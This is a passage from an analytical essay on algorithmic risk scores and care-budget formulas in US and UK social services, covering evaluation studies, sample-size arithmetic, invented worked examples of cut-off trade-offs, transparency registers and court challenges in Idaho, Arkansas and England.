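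The largest study, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024), examined 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states. These counties used risk models at a later stage, during investigations rather than at the hotline. In 116 of them the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags children with a predicted risk above 50 per cent so that a supervisor reviews the file. Eiermann matched investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. The scores were proprietary, so Eiermann had to estimate which children the tools would have rated as high-risk.

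Investigators confirm maltreatment in about one investigation in five. After adoption, this rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. It fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children and 0.8 for Black children, with no clear change for white children. Among the tenth of children at highest estimated risk, the rate rose by 2.1 points. These children were more likely to come from families on public assistance.

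The share of children with another confirmation within 12 months rose by 1.3 points, which makes it harder to interpret the other results as better targeting. Investigators may have dismissed cases too readily the first time, or they may have been better at recognising maltreatment the second time because they then had the tool. Eiermann advises caution about whether the tools caused the rise, because a check using a false adoption date cast some doubt on the result. The study also has no comparison counties without a tool, so it can't fully separate the tools' effects from those of other changes that year. It found no sign that the tools reduced repeat maltreatment, which is one of their main purposes.

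Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, examine the saving agencies most often hope for, which is fewer investigations of low-risk families. A large western US county introduced a tool in December 2021, but its software could display the score only to teams that met in the morning. This should have made the afternoon teams a natural comparison group. Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score made staff less likely to investigate low-risk referrals but no more likely to investigate high-risk ones, and that the effect weakened over time.

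The design is weaker than it first appears. The dataset has about 130,000 records, each covering one child on one referral, but the main regressions use only 6,845. The abstract describes a comparison of how the gap between morning and afternoon teams changed after the launch, but according to the discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, and nobody knows how much of that gap existed before. With every control included, use of the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for low-risk referrals, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

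The paper's figures on repeat reports also conflict. In one analysis, children were 3 percentage points less likely to have another report within two years if the team had used the tool. In another, they were 5 points more likely (56 per cent against 51). There are no hospital records to help resolve this. The families who avoided an investigation may have been fine, but the study doesn't show that they were. Vaithianathan, who develops such tools, also has a stake in the answer.

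Haim and Vaithianathan find that the score predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did, and suggest that agencies consider investigating high-scoring referrals unless the team gives a reason not to. In the Colorado trial, however, Grimon and Mills found little to gain from such a rule. Much of the disagreement comes from how success is measured, since a rule based on a score that predicts removals well may not prevent injuries.

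### The claim that deaths fell by 23 per cent

FREOPP makes a much bigger claim. It associates the AFST with a 23 per cent fall in children's deaths and near-deaths in Allegheny and a fall of about 20 per cent in repeat reports, but gives no study, dates or number of cases alongside these figures. For findings of this kind, it points to a framework from the advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures, which it says highlights results from several places, so the original analysis remains unidentified. It is neither of the two Allegheny evaluations above. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did not measure deaths, and Rittenhouse and colleagues state that their paper does not address the algorithm's overall effect on welfare.

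The claim can still be tested for plausibility. The county counted 21 deaths and near-deaths among reported children in almost five years. A 23 per cent fall would reduce that to about 16, but a change at least that large would happen by chance about four times in ten. To be reasonably sure that a 23 per cent fall was real, an analyst would need about 130 cases in the earlier period, which would take 30 years to accumulate at Allegheny's rate. A wider definition, such as all child deaths and near-deaths in the county, would supply more cases but include many children whom nobody had ever reported to the hotline.

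The score would also have needed to work remarkably well to prevent five deaths or near-deaths by getting more of the right families investigated. It can affect only screening decisions, and staff had already screened in 11 of the 21 children, so those five would have had to come from the other ten.

The county's own evaluation does not support the claim about repeat reports either. It found that the share of screened-out children reported again within 60 days rose from 15.0 to 15.8 per cent. FREOPP also says that independent evaluations found more consistent screening, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners they could compare. Deaths may still have fallen, but the 23 per cent figure shouldn't appear in a case for buying a tool until somebody publishes yearly counts, a definition and a comparison with similar counties.

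### How many children a safety test needs

Small numbers also make it hard to detect a rise in severe harm, which is what an agency should worry about when it raises a cut-off. Suppose that a share *p₁* of children suffer some event under the old cut-off and *p₂* under the new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

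*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The table applies this to two events. The first happens to 1.3 per cent of children, close to Colorado's rate of hospital visits coded as maltreatment. The second happens to one child in 4,000, roughly the rate of deaths and near-deaths in Allegheny's records.

| Rise to be detected | Children per group, event at 1.3% | Children per group, event at 1 in 4,000 |
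|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21,400 | 1,130,000 |
| 50% | 5,900 | 314,000 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 94,000 |

Even if its two groups were equal, the Colorado hospital sample was barely large enough to detect a doubling of maltreatment visits. In Allegheny, the referrals that screeners can close include about 1,900 children a month. At that rate, a trial would need eight years to detect a doubling of deaths and near-deaths, and about a century to detect a rise of a quarter. These figures are slightly too low because siblings tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than unrelated children. With Colorado's family sizes and a moderate correlation between siblings, a trial would need about a fifth more children.

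A pilot with no deaths therefore provides very little reassurance. If an agency closes 2,000 cases under a new rule and no child dies or nearly dies, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, six times the rate in the table.

For the same reason, it is harder to show that an agency has saved money without making children less safe than to show that children are safer for the same money. If a trial the size of Colorado's had found exactly the same number of injury visits in both groups, its margin of error would still have included a rise of about 22 per cent. Ruling out a rise of more than 5 per cent would have required about 20 times as many children, or nearly 70,000. A single county is unlikely to reach that number quickly, but several could pool their referrals and link them to state hospital records, as the Colorado researchers did for one county. An agency that can't wait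 for such a study can track more common injuries and have outside reviewers read every case of severe harm below the cut-off.

### Reporting each goal on its own line

Agencies often combine all the results into one figure, such as "accuracy" or "net benefit", so a saving can cancel out a missed child without anyone noticing. A better report lists missed cases, harm to families, staff time and money separately, without combining them into a total.

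In the example below, the invented agency receives 10,000 reports a year and is considering raising its cut-off from a risk of 0.20 to 0.30. We assume that 50 per cent of the children above 0.30 need protection, as do 25 per cent of those between the two cut-offs and 5 per cent of those below 0.20. Each investigation takes 20 hours at $50 an hour.

| Line | Where the figure comes from | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.30 | Change |
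|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | Agency records | 4,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 |
| Missed cases: children who needed protection and got no visit | Outside review of closed reports | 300 | 550 | +250 |
| Missed cases: hospital visits for injury within a year | Hospital records | 1,200 | 1,250 | +50 |
| Harm to families: unneeded investigations | Outside review of investigated reports | 2,250 | 1,500 | −750 |
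| Harm to families: children removed and sent home within a month | Court records | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Staff time | Timesheets | 80,000 hours | 60,000 hours | −20,000 hours |
| Money: agency spending on investigations | Accounts | $4.0m | $3.0m | −$1.0m |
| Money: agency spending on missed children who return in crisis | Accounts, two years later | $0.7m | $1.3m | +$0.6m |
| Money: hospital treatment | Insurers' records | $4.8m | $5.0m | +$0.2m |

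A budget paper would probably report the saving of $1 million, but after two years the agency is only $400,000 better off, and the public as a whole $200,000. The agency has also missed 250 more children and spared 750 families an investigation they didn't need. Board members can reasonably disagree about whether to accept this exchange, but they would be working from the same figures.

The first missed-cases line is the hardest to fill in, because nobody visited these families. Reviewers could take a random sample of 500 closed reports and check them against later hospital, school and police records. If 25 of the children turned out to have needed protection, the estimate for all 6,000 closed reports would be 300, with a range of about 185 to 415 to allow for sampling error. The agency should publish the range with the estimate.

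If the agency changes its model and its cut-off together, the table needs another column for the new model with the old number of investigations. Suppose that a better model would miss only 200 children with 4,000 investigations, and 300 with 3,000. A before-and-after report would correctly show that the agency had cut 1,000 investigations without missing any more children. The extra column would show that the agency could have reached 100 more children with its existing staff, but chose to use the whole improvement to save money.

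## Writing the trade-off down and separating the two goals

That table shows a board the consequences of a cut-off, but the board must still decide who may set it, where cost may enter the calculation and what to record in the files. An agency has five main options. It can assess need first and apply the budget in a separate, recorded step. It can keep two scores with two owners, or set a level of danger above which cost may not count. It can let elected members or a public panel set the cut-off. It can also publish the implied price with a log of every change. An agency can combine these options, but each has drawbacks.

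### One thousand families under two rules

In this invented example, an agency assesses 1,000 families for help at home and has $2.75 million to spend. Each family gets a danger score, which is the percentage chance that a child will come to serious harm without help. Assessors treat a score of 30 or more as a need for help.

Under the first rule, software subtracts one point from a family's danger score for every $1,000 that the help would cost, and the agency funds families from the highest combined score down until the money runs out. Under the second, assessors record the danger score without considering cost. The budget holder then funds every family with a danger score of at least 70, followed by as many of the others as the money allows.

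| Families | Danger score | Cost of help per family | Blended score | Result under the blended score | Result under the two-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80 | $5,000 | 75 | Helped | Helped |
| 50 | 80 | $40,000 | 40 | "Low priority" | Helped |
| 400 | 50 | $5,000 | 45 | Helped | Waiting list |
| 100 | 50 | $20,000 | 30 | "Low priority" | Waiting list |
| 300 | 5 | $5,000 | 0 | "Low priority" | No help needed |

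Both rules spend the whole $2.75 million and leave $4 million of needed help unfunded, but different families go without help. Under the blended score, these are 50 families in the greatest danger, who are excluded because their help is expensive. Under the two-step rule, they are 400 families in less danger whose help is cheap.

The two methods also leave different records. The blended score gives 450 families the same label, although 300 of them never needed help and 50 are in as much danger as anyone on the list. A parent who asks why will hear that her family scored 40 and the cut-off was 45. The two-step rule produces a waiting list of 500 families, each with a danger score and a stated reason. Clearing the waiting list would cost $4 million, half of which would pay for the 400 cheaper cases.

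The two-step rule is not obviously better for children. If help halves the risk, the blended score prevents serious harm in 160 families and the two-step rule in only 80. The difference comes from the floor of 70, which directs $2 million to 50 expensive families and prevents harm in 20 of them. The same money would help 400 cheaper families and prevent harm in 100. A board could still defend the floor if it thought harm in the 50 families would be more than five times as serious as harm in the 400, or if it believed an agency may not abandon the children in most danger, whatever the cost. People disagree about this in good faith, and a score cannot resolve the disagreement.

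The board could drop the floor and still separate the steps, funding exactly the 550 families that the blended score selects. The other 50 families' files would then read "danger 80, not funded because of cost" instead of "priority 40". Those children would be no safer that week, but their parents and caseworkers would know what to object to, and the board would know that including them would cost $2 million.

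### Where the budget can still get in

Some English councils already use software that works roughly in two steps. Imosphere's *Formulate Practitioner Reference Pack (V9)* (2022) is a supplier's guide for staff who use Formulate to estimate adults' care budgets. The worker records what the person would need without anyone's help, choosing the higher of two answers when unsure. The software allocates support for those needs, deducts what unpaid carers are able and willing to do, adds breaks for the main carer if the strain is high enough, and adjusts for where the person will live. It applies "local rates and decisions" only after all of this.

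Formulate can also give each person a need band from 1 to 12 and a breakdown in units of care that leaves out hourly rates. An auditor could use both to compare the units people in the same band receive from year to year. If people in band 7 averaged 14 units a week last year and 12 this year, a change in the price of care would not explain the fall.

A council's budget can affect the estimate at the last step. If an estimate looks too low and the assessment answers are right, Imosphere tells staff that the council's own settings may be the cause. The council may have left out transport or household tasks, or set rates that differ from what the care costs. Staff can therefore find out that the council made a local decision, but the person who needs the care may not. Keeping this step properly separate would mean showing that person the estimates from before and after the local settings, along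 with the decision that made the difference. The *Care and support statutory guidance* already requires councils to give people a record of their assessment, so councils could print this information there.

"Need first" also depends on when the council measures need. Under the same guidance, a council may pause an assessment while someone tries, say, a short course of help to regain lost skills, and then assess the remaining need. This makes sense if the course is available and works, but if it has a three-month queue, the pause becomes a waiting list that no one counts. The file should show the date of the pause, the date the help began and what the person needed on the first day.

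Giving the two scores different owners makes it harder for one goal to influence the other. A senior social worker could own the needs score and the finance director the price table, with neither able to alter the other's. Staff at the Wisconsin agency preferred the assessment that did not set anyone's pay, which is mildly encouraging. But a finance director can still pressure a colleague informally, and the two owners can blame each other when someone goes without care. Letting the social worker publish the number of people at each level of need without finance's approval would help.

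### Floors, panels and logs

The example showed what a floor can cost. A floor can also be manipulated. If a score of 70 guarantees funding, caseworkers will find reasons to enter 70, much as they do near a payment boundary, and an agency short of money can raise the threshold to 75. A floor defined by events is harder to manipulate than one defined by a score. In Pennsylvania, for example, according to the ACLU audit, state law requires an investigation when an allegation includes abuse or severe neglect, so the AFST has no part in those screening decisions.

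Elected members are the natural people to set a cut-off, because they also set the budget and voters can remove them. But they are tempted to announce a cautious cut-off without funding it. Staff then have to ration visits informally, which hides the conflict again. One remedy is to hold a single vote on both the cut-off and the money for the visits it requires.

A public panel can include people whom councillors rarely hear from, such as parents who have been through an investigation. Residents seem willing to make hard choices about money. Public Health Dorset's *Dorset Council’s budget tool shows the tough choices behind spending decisions* reports that 745 people used an online simulator to adjust spending on services such as adult social care, waste and highways. But choosing between care and road repairs is more familiar than weighing the risk of missing a child in danger against the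 risk of a needless investigation, and people who volunteer for a budget simulator may not resemble those who depend on social care. A panel probably works best as an adviser, with councillors voting on its recommendation in public.

A log is worth keeping because people make some of these choices casually. The ACLU found a footnote in which the AFST's developers called one threshold "rather arbitrary" and based on trial and error. That threshold governed which data went into the model, so it could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis affected the family's chance of an investigation. The county also changed its screening rules several times while version 2 was in use. Even with the county's data and model weights, the auditors had to qualify their description of the rule then in force with "to our knowledge".

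A useful entry could be short and take a few minutes to write. For the staffing cut in the earlier example, it might read: "1 July. Cut-off raised from 0.20 to 0.30. Reason: a quarter fewer investigators. Effect: 1,000 fewer investigations a year; implied price down from 4 to 2.3. Approved by the director." Logging every technical adjustment would make the important ones hard to find, so an agency might publish only those that change the outcome for more than, say, 1 per cent of cases.

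### The case against publishing a price

A director has good reason to dread that entry, because a newspaper will report that the county thinks a missed child is worth 2.3 visits, and a lawyer will read the figure out in court after the next death. The director may therefore refuse to let anyone calculate the figure, or may lower the cut-off until it sounds acceptable.

Defensive spending of that kind also hurts people. Suppose the agency lowers its cut-off from 0.20 to 0.10. This implies that missing one child who needs protection is as bad as 9 unneeded investigations, up from 4. If the change adds 2,000 investigations at an average risk of 0.15, investigators will reach 300 more children who need protection and visit 1,700 more families who don't. Under the old ratio, missing those 300 children was as bad as 1,200 unneeded investigations, fewer than the 1,700 added, so the board would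 be approving a change it had recently considered harmful. The agency would also have to take the money from other services, perhaps family support.

These are serious objections, but a death will create pressure to lower the cut-off even if it is unpublished, and nobody outside the agency will then see the 1,700 other families affected by the decision. A log at least lets outsiders consider them. The agency could also use less provocative wording by publishing the outcome rate at the cut-off: "Of every 100 families who only just qualify for a visit, about 20 have a child who needs protection." Readers could work out the trade-off from that sentence, and the agency would not have to weigh a child against a number of visits in a press release. Neither side has much evidence about how the public would react, because agencies rarely, if ever, publish the trade-off their cut-off implies.

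The objection that people will game a published cut-off is weaker for risk scores than for needs scores. The AFST relies heavily on past records, and the ACLU criticises it because families can't change many of them. A parent who knows the cut-off is 18 can't erase an old juvenile probation record. She might avoid mental health treatment if she knew it raised her score, but that risk comes from publishing the model's inputs, and an agency can publish a cut-off without them. With a needs score, knowing the payment boundaries makes it easier to exaggerate needs, though assessors usually learn them anyway.

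Such a log can be useful even if hardly anyone reads it, just as most people benefit when an analyst reads company accounts that they don't read themselves. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of public attitudes to algorithms, participants had little personal interest in the details but still felt that every category of information should be open to citizens and experts.

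Openness should also appeal to people who think agencies are right to ration. English adult care law allows some rationing. According to *Should establishing and/or agreeing on how the care is best provided*, a web page from the advice organisation CASCAIDr, a council must do enough that the person's difficulties no longer have a significant impact on their wellbeing, taking account of what matters most to them, but it need not meet their needs in the best way possible. The budget is then whatever that costs in the local market. A council may therefore choose the cheaper of two adequate care plans, and someone who accepts rationing would object only if it hid that cost was the reason.

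That argument seems mostly right, except for the word "only". A council could publish a cut-off that misses most endangered teenagers, and publishing it would not make it fair. It could also openly ration a service it has a legal duty to provide. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation drew a related distinction in a 2021 report, warning that "legality is not the same as legitimacy". The Centre was concerned about the use of legal powers to gather large amounts of sensitive data instead of building trust. According to The Bristol Cable (2026), the report stayed unpublished until journalists obtained it through a records request.

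### What Allegheny's ethical review asked

An agency may commission an ethical review to try to settle these questions before launch. Allegheny County Department of Human Services asked two academics, Tim Dare from Auckland and Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley, to review the planned AFST, and published their analysis with its own response in March 2017. The analysis covered nine topics, including consent, stigma, race, staff training and whether the services offered to families would work. Dare and Gambrill concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations.

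Dare and Gambrill's central argument was that the tool should be judged against the screeners already making these decisions, who made errors and had biases of their own. They argued that a more accurate tool would wrongly stigmatise fewer families and miss fewer children, and they found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate one.

The last of the nine topics was money. The tool's benefits had to outweigh its burdens on families, and the reviewers thought this would take adequate funding. They said the county therefore must not treat the AFST as "an opportunity to reduce child protection resourcing", or move staff in ways that would prevent those benefits. The county's response discussed consent, errors, race, training, monitoring and the quality of services, but never mentioned resourcing. The county agreed with the reviewers' conclusions in general terms,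 so the omission isn't a refusal. But it made no commitment that residents could later hold it to, such as publishing its yearly spending on investigations and family services.

The reviewers observed that a model makes errors at any threshold, and that a higher one would reduce false positives but have some other drawback. They did not ask where the threshold should be, who should choose it or how many needless investigations would be as bad as one missed child. The accuracy argument doesn't settle those questions. Two counties could use the same excellent model, with one investigating the top 15 per cent of reports and the other the top 40 per cent, and the review would give no reason to prefer either.

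It also included the developers' finding that when screeners had to order a home visit before deciding, they were more inclined to screen out Black children. Without that requirement, they were more inclined to screen in Black children than white ones. Dare and Gambrill took this as a sign that visits correct for bias. The county still went on to lower the age below which visits were compulsory, while allowing more discretionary ones. It mentioned the finding alongside these decisions in its response, under ethical considerations. The discretionary visits may have made up for the lost compulsory ones, but the county's response included no estimate of either number.

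### What a public register asks for

The UK has a national register of algorithms used in government, and its entry form is a reasonable guide to what officials think the public should know. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), central government departments must publish an entry for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Councils are only encouraged to do so. The form has fields for the tool's purpose and benefits, the senior person responsible, the process it replaced, the alternatives considered, how staff review its results, how people can appeal, and how well the model performs.

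None of those fields covers a cut-off, the name of whoever set it, or which benefit takes priority if two conflict. An optional field is for describing the tool's rules and criteria, so a council could already use it to record a social care tool's cut-off and rank its objectives. The guidance illustrates this with an invented example about school places, in which a council lists its model's objectives in order, beginning with families' preferred schools, and publishes a fairness score below which it will reconfigure the model.

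The guidance is more cautious about publicity than that example suggests, and treats media attention as a risk for communications teams to manage. It advises care with technical details that could help people game a tool, but notes that information on how the tool fits into the wider decision may still be safe to release. That arguably includes a cut-off.

Few councils have entries. The register's list of organisations, in *Algorithmic transparency records*, had 37 names in June 2026, only nine of them councils. Devon was not among them, although Devon County Council's *Algorithms and machine learned systems* confirms that the council uses an Imosphere algorithm to estimate care budgets. Devon also publishes its rates and rules on its website, so a missing entry doesn't always mean secrecy. An entry doesn't give a council's whole history either. Bristol's entry covers a model that predicts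 which young people will be out of education, employment or training. The Bristol Cable reports that at least two other models were built on the same database, to predict sexual and criminal exploitation, and that the council says it no longer uses them.

Dorset's tool does the same task as Devon's. Its entry in *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, which the council wrote with the supplier, Imosphere, gives its purpose as providing "fair, accurate and financially sustainable personal budgets". In a contract notice, Dorset Council (2026) describes the one-year, £46,830 purchase as support for "budgetary decision making". Both goals are at least public. Dorset should be asked what it does when a fair and accurate budget isn't financially sustainable.

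Ealing Council's *Adult Social Care Annual Financial Expenditure Forecast* is a fuller entry from social care. The London borough's finance department uses machine learning to predict the coming year's spending on adult care, and the strategic director for resources is responsible for the forecast. Earlier forecasts had often been wrong by tens of millions of pounds. The first version of the new one already had data for the first three quarters of the year, which helped it come within £47,000 on spending of £112 million.

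This is good practice in one respect, because the budget tool belongs to finance and, according to the council, produces totals by service rather than results for individual clients. But part of the forecast comes from another model, which predicts people's long-term care risk. The council says that accurate forecasts help services see when they need "additional measures to stay inside budgets", though it doesn't list those measures. It also left the fields for alternatives and appeals blank.

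Ealing's performance figures show why a register should require cut-offs. The council reports an AUC (the chance of ranking a random pair of people correctly) of 0.91 and an overall accuracy of 83 per cent, but a balanced accuracy of only 54 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages classified correctly in each group, so if there are two groups, guessing would score 50. A model could produce such figures if it ranked people well but used a cut-off that classified 98 per cent of the larger group correctly and only 10 per cent of the smaller one. The entry gives neither the groups nor the cut-off, so nobody outside the council can tell whether this is what happened.

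Ealing's impact assessment deals mainly with data protection and the financial case for better forecasting. The risks it lists are a shortage of skilled staff, the loss of a server, how long to keep old data, unauthorised access, and unusual events such as COVID that could make the model out of date. It doesn't list the risk that a forecast of overspending could lead the council to give somebody less care.

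## Challenging a decision or a whole system

Someone who loses care because of a forecast or a score can usually appeal. A reviewer then checks whether the assessor recorded the right answers and whether staff followed the rules. But the cut-off and the price table are among those rules, so a reviewer hearing one person's appeal seldom examines the trade-off between protection and money.

### What happens in an individual appeal

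Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with developmental disabilities, reached a hearing. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) describes the notice that his sister and guardian received in September 2025. The notice put his funding level at "Intermediate" and said the level "has been redetermined and has not changed". It gave no dollar figure, but his yearly budget was falling from about $194,000 to $126,000.

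At the hearing, Bessey's family pointed out wrong answers in his assessment, including those about his medications, health conditions, unpaid support and race. The state's order listed these errors but upheld the cut because Bessey "did not demonstrate that a change to any of the responses" would affect his funding. To demonstrate that, he would have needed the scoring method and the boundaries between funding tiers. According to the petition, the state's regulations contain neither. The petition presents one side's case, but it quotes the order directly.

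The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) explains in general how the scoring works. Software turns assessment answers into an index, where 1.0 means the person needs an average amount of support, and the state uses the index to assign a budget tier. Suppose a higher tier began at 1.40. A person at 1.38 might move up if one answer were corrected, while a person at 1.10 probably wouldn't. Without knowing the boundary, neither could tell whether an appeal was worth making.

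Families with a risk score are even less able to challenge it, because many don't know that it exists. Washington (2025) interviewed 13 Black parents in New York City for *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, and only two knew that the child protection agency used algorithms, though the sample is too small to give a citywide rate. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that Allegheny County didn't allow families to know their scores at the time. A family lawyer recalled that a judge had demanded a score and the county had resisted because it didn't want the number to influence the case.

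Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, said she opposed giving parents their scores because it might discourage them from seeking help. But rumours about the tool could also discourage them, and a parent who can't see the score can't notice if it is based on someone else's record. In Colorado, by contrast, Douglas County said it would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted its tool, and a manager there said it would be unethical not to.

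Dalton also pointed out that court cases have a judge, lawyers on both sides and evidence. These protect parents against an unjustified removal, but the judge decides what to do about the danger an investigator found, and has little reason to ask whether the investigator should have come. An agency can also argue that the score was only advice, so there is no algorithmic decision to appeal.

Nobody appeals when the agency wrongly screens out a report about a child. If complaints are the only check on a cut-off for investigations, the agency will hear mainly from families it investigated unnecessarily. With home care budgets, it will hear mainly from people who got too little. Neither group's appeals can show whether the overall balance between protecting people and saving money is right.

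### What each route can order

| Route | What it can produce | How close it gets to the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review or agency hearing | Corrected answers, a fresh assessment, sometimes a new budget | Rarely reaches the cut-off or price table, which usually bind the reviewer too |
| Ombudsman | Usually recommendations: an apology, a payment, a change of policy | Can examine the whole system, but the agency can often decline |
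| Court | An order that freezes a cut, cancels a decision, bans a formula or forces disclosure | Can strike down a method, but usually leaves the agency to choose the next one |
| Data protection claim | Access to a score, an explanation, human review, compensation | Can expose how a score led to a result, but seldom decides whether the cut-off is right |
| Civil rights complaint | An investigation, a settlement, a lawsuit or a threat to federal funding | Can reach the cut-off if it unlawfully disadvantages a protected group |
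| Legislature | New rules on scoring, overrides and publication, and more or less money | Can set both the cut-off and the budget |

A department can simply "note" an ombudsman's main recommendation, as the IAT inquiry showed. Waiting for a complaint to finish can also use up the time for seeking judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. In England, a claimant must normally apply promptly and within three months.

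### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho cut the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities in 2011, and some of them sued in January 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, says on its page about the case that the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets". Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill froze the cuts and made the state disclose how it calculated budgets.

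U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes a simple sum:

*budget = constant + an adjustment for each answer*

An assessor described one woman's needs, and the software assigned a dollar amount to each. It started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

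The prices came from poor data. The state began with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had missing information or identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The court put the loss at 66 per cent, which is roughly right only if one leaves out the first 1,300.)

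The state's own officials estimated that the formula gave between 10 and 15 per cent of people too little, but the state had never checked. It had meant to test the formula regularly, but its lawyers advised it to stop any testing while the case continued. When staff reconsidered disputed budgets, they raised 62 per cent of them. Like the Australian review results, this isn't an error rate, but it is strikingly high for a safeguard that the state later abolished.

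The remaining appeal process couldn't make up for this. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a standard the legislature imposed in 2011 that nobody had defined in writing. A hearing officer could send a decision back but could not change a budget. People could not use the assessment booklet as evidence at their own hearings because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them who might help.

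In March 2016, the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in breach of the constitutional right to due process. It told the state to write down its standards, explain its refusals, let people use the relevant parts of the booklet and make sure each person had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. The state also had to improve the formula and test it regularly.

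The ruling came close to addressing the trade-off but did not settle it. Idaho had argued that the average person spent less than their budget, and the judge replied that an average surplus could exist alongside hundreds of inadequate budgets. The judge also said the court wasn't requiring perfection, but did not say what share of inadequate budgets would be acceptable or how much the state should spend.

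The freeze on cuts had the larger financial effect. It restored about $30 million a year in support, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that, until a new system is ready, each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011.

Idaho has still not replaced its formula. According to U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), after the court approved a settlement in January 2017, the state aimed to replace the formula within two years, but missed that target and then a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen an assessment whose publisher refused to release the user's manual to the people being assessed. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the court ruled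 that making budget decisions while hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025 the judge found the state in contempt and ordered it to pay the other side's costs of monitoring the settlement for a year. By January 2026, according to Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), the state had started over.

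Before buying an assessment, an agency should therefore get the publisher's written permission to show the manual to anyone whose support depends on the assessment. The case also shows how much work it takes for claimants to challenge a formula. By 2016 the lawyers' fees alone had passed $400,000, although the state had to pay them.

### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas lost in court for a narrower reason, which made it easier for the state to keep its formula. In January 2016 an algorithm replaced nurses' decisions about how many hours of home care disabled people received. Seven people sued a year later, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of the state supreme court's first ruling. The court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours and decided that they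 could challenge the rule without first using the agency's own appeals process. The second point matters to anyone challenging a whole system, because an agency hearing might take months to correct one person's answers and never examine the formula.

In May 2018 the trial judge banned the formula for everyone. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge did so because the public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. The state could keep the formula if it adopted the rule properly, since the judge did not rule that the hours were too few.

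The state could not easily return to the old method either. The federal agency that helps pay for the programme said it would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", in an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The state passed an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The trial judge held the state in contempt, but the supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Womack, 2019), the supreme court dismissed the remaining appeal because, by April 2019, the state had adopted a new rule and the trial judge had lifted the ban.

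The replacement system led to another case. Three people whose care the state cut or ended in 2019 appealed at once and asked to keep their care during the appeal, which was their constitutional right. The state cut it anyway, and they went without meals, baths and medical treatment. Legal Aid of Arkansas had warned the state about this failure at least 18 times, according to its *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). A federal appeals court ruled in December 2022 that the three could sue state officials personally. The officials settled for $460,000, and the state agreed to change its notices and appeals for about 11,000 people.

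The first case won publicity and time, and the second won a working appeal process. Neither established how many hours a person needs, so a future formula could still give too few.

### English rulings on indicative budgets

English courts have accepted formulas for care budgets, provided councils can explain the result. In *R (Savva) v Kensington and Chelsea*, a woman with serious health problems challenged a personal budget of about £170 a week. The council had started from a points-based estimate, and a panel had set the final sum without saying why it was enough. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that a council may use such a formula as a starting point but must give reasons for the final figure. A short list of the services needed, with the time and hourly cost assumed for each, would usually be enough. The council had to retake its decision.

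*R (KM) v Cambridgeshire* reached the Supreme Court in 2012. KM was a 26-year-old man who was born without eyes and had severe physical and learning disabilities. The council offered about £85,000 a year, much less than an independent social worker had calculated. The court said that after finding a starting figure, a council should cost the person's services in reasonable detail to check whether that figure is too high or too low. The council's first explanations were inadequate, but it had supplied the missing information by the time of the hearing, and KM lost.

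Charities had hoped the court would also reconsider *Barry*, a 1997 ruling that let councils consider their own resources when assessing need. The court held that KM's case didn't raise the issue. The Care Act 2014 has since replaced councils' own eligibility thresholds with national criteria, so a council can no longer raise its threshold to save money. It can still save money when it decides how much support will meet an eligible need.

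Costed reasons help most at that point. Suppose a plan needs 14 hours of help a week, local agencies charge £24 an hour, and the council offers £280 a week. That buys 11 hours and 40 minutes. The council must then argue either that the person needs fewer hours or that care is available at £20 an hour, and the person can check both claims. Without the breakdown, the person sees only the total and can't check how the council reached it. But a court that finds the reasons inadequate will normally send the decision back to the council, which may lawfully reach the same figure with better reasons.

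### When a score counts as a decision

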